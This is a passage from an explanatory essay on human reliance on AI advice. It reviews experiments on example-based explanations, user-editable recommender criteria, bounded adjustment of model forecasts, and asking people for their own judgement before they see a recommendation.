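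Explanations based on checkable facts do not always help people reject wrong advice. In the used-car experiment, the explanations referred to things people could look for in the listing, such as the condition of the car in the photographs. They raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but rejection of wrong advice did not improve (40.0 per cent without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them). Someone can confirm that a car has scratches and low mileage and still not know whether €9,000 is too much for it.

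Checking also takes time, but designers could shorten it by showing users the one or two facts that would change the recommendation if wrong. For the chiffchaff and the willow warbler, that might mean showing a close-up of the wing beside a labelled photograph of each species.

### Showing similar examples

Seeing similar cases can help people who find it hard to judge features and weights. The birdwatcher can compare her photograph with others that the app rates as similar, without deciding how much wingtips should count. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the examples also showed where the AI had been wrong about similar people, and participants made good use of this.

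*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people switched to correct advice more often when they were given examples than when they were given explanations based on features (higher relative AI reliance). But they also gave up more of their right answers to follow wrong advice when they were given examples than when they were given no explanation (lower relative self-reliance). Both estimates were very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in self-reliance runs from about 1 to 25 per cent.

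Raees and Papangelis list both example-based and feature-based explanations among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance in the experiments they reviewed. One possible reason for the mixed results is that different kinds of examples have different effects. A similar photograph makes the app's answer easier to believe, but one that the app got wrong gives the user a reason to doubt it. Examples of the second kind require a collection of cases with known answers, including the system's mistakes, which a company may be reluctant to show.

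### Letting people edit the criteria

If a recommender's criteria don't match the user's, the obvious solution is to let the user edit them. The museum visitor could delete "ships" from her profile and add "movement". Many participants in the Amsterdam experiment, who couldn't edit their profiles, would probably have liked to.

But people don't necessarily know which criteria will produce good recommendations. Annika Wærn studied this with ConCall, a system that selected conference announcements for its users. ConCall compared each announcement with the user's profile and improved the profile when the user marked announcements as relevant or not (Brusilovsky and Tasso, 2004, *Preface to Special Issue on User Modeling for Web Information Retrieval*). In *User Involvement in Automatic Filtering* (2004), Wærn examined what happens when users also edit their profiles by hand, and found that people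 often could not recognise a good profile or improve one.

This is a serious problem for the idea that people can judge a recommender by looking at its criteria. They may be able to say whether a profile describes their interests but not predict which announcements it will select. A word that looks irrelevant may be good at separating the conferences someone wants from those she doesn't, much as the word "I" helped the E-meter estimate mood. Removing that word would make the profile worse at selecting announcements, even though it would seem to describe her interests better.

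*Representation of Electronic Mail Filtering Profiles*, a paper on software that sorts email, points out that people may have more confidence in one way of displaying a filtering profile than in another that is equally accurate. Choosing the display people like best could therefore raise their opinion of the system without making that opinion more accurate.

A better approach might be to let people change the criteria they have authority over and leave the measurements alone. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CritLens*, describe a system that does roughly this for choices based on customer reviews. A language model proposes criteria and gives each a weight. The user can add criteria, change the weights and trace every score back to the reviews behind it. The total for each product is:

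Total score = sum of (weight of each criterion × product's score on that criterion)

Suppose one printer scores 9 for colour and 4 for speed, and another scores 5 and 8. A design team that weights colour at 0.7 and speed at 0.3 gets totals of 7.5 and 5.9, so it should buy the first printer. A finance department with the opposite weights gets 5.5 and 7.1, so it should buy the second. The departments have different priorities, but they can use the same scores.

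When the user changes a weight, she immediately sees how the ranking changes, which she can't see by reading a profile. Adding criteria may be just as important, since the language model's first set of criteria covered less than 60 per cent of the review text in the case studies by Wu and colleagues. However, only eight people took part in their user study, which is too few to show whether the system leads to better choices. Using the system is also a lot of work for everyday purchases, and the researchers intend it for people who have to justify their decisions.

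### Letting people adjust the answer

People can also correct a system's output without changing its criteria. Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. All knew that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they could earn up to $5 for accuracy.

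Some people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it. Others could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or change 10 of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked. People who could make changes were considerably more likely to choose the model, and they made more accurate forecasts as a result. In a further experiment, the size of the allowed changes had little effect on people's choice, so they seemed to want some control, but not necessarily much.

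Limiting how far people can adjust a forecast also limits how much they can add to the model's error. If the model is wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average and nobody can move a forecast by more than 10, the average error can't exceed 27.5, even if every adjustment is in the wrong direction. A limit like this might suit the fashion allocators who overruled a simple model because they thought they had found a mistake in it. They could act on what they knew about a store without discarding the whole recommendation.

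A limit also blocks large corrections that are right. For example, an allocator who knows that a store will be closed next week needs to cut that store's order to zero. A company could allow such exceptions but ask for a reason, then check later whether they helped.

Control makes people more willing to use a system, but doesn't necessarily help them judge how good it is. In another of these experiments, people who could adjust the model's forecasts were more likely to believe that it was better than they were, although the model was the same. This belief was more accurate if the model really was better. But being able to adjust a bad model might also make people think more highly of it, which the experiments did not test.

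### Asking for a judgement first

People who have already made their own decision can compare the advice with it. In the third apartment-pricing experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the visible formula did not harm people who had first given their own price. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice, among the measures that improved appropriate reliance.

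Requiring doctors to write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's has two main drawbacks. Doctors will take longer over every patient, including those for whom the AI would only have confirmed what they thought. The requirement can also make them stubborn, because people tend to favour an answer they already have, as the students in Yaniv's experiment did.

A rough comparison of two experiments suggests how large this effect could be. In Suresh and colleagues' experiment, people saw the recommendation together with the question. Judging by how they did on their own, about 72 per cent of those who would have been wrong followed correct advice, and about 56 per cent of those who would have been right followed wrong advice. In the hotel review experiment, people who saw no explanations had already committed to an answer, and the figures for them were 30 and 28 per cent.

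The tasks were different, so the first answer may explain only part of this gap. If it does explain part of it, asking people for a first answer protects them from bad advice but also makes them miss good advice. Asking would then be most useful where people are competent and a wrong recommendation could do serious harm, and least useful where the system is much better than they are.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them a recommendation also affects what researchers can learn about the other designs. Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios require this first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for one. Most apps and websites show their recommendations straight away, so their users may follow both good and bad advice more readily than people in these experiments do.
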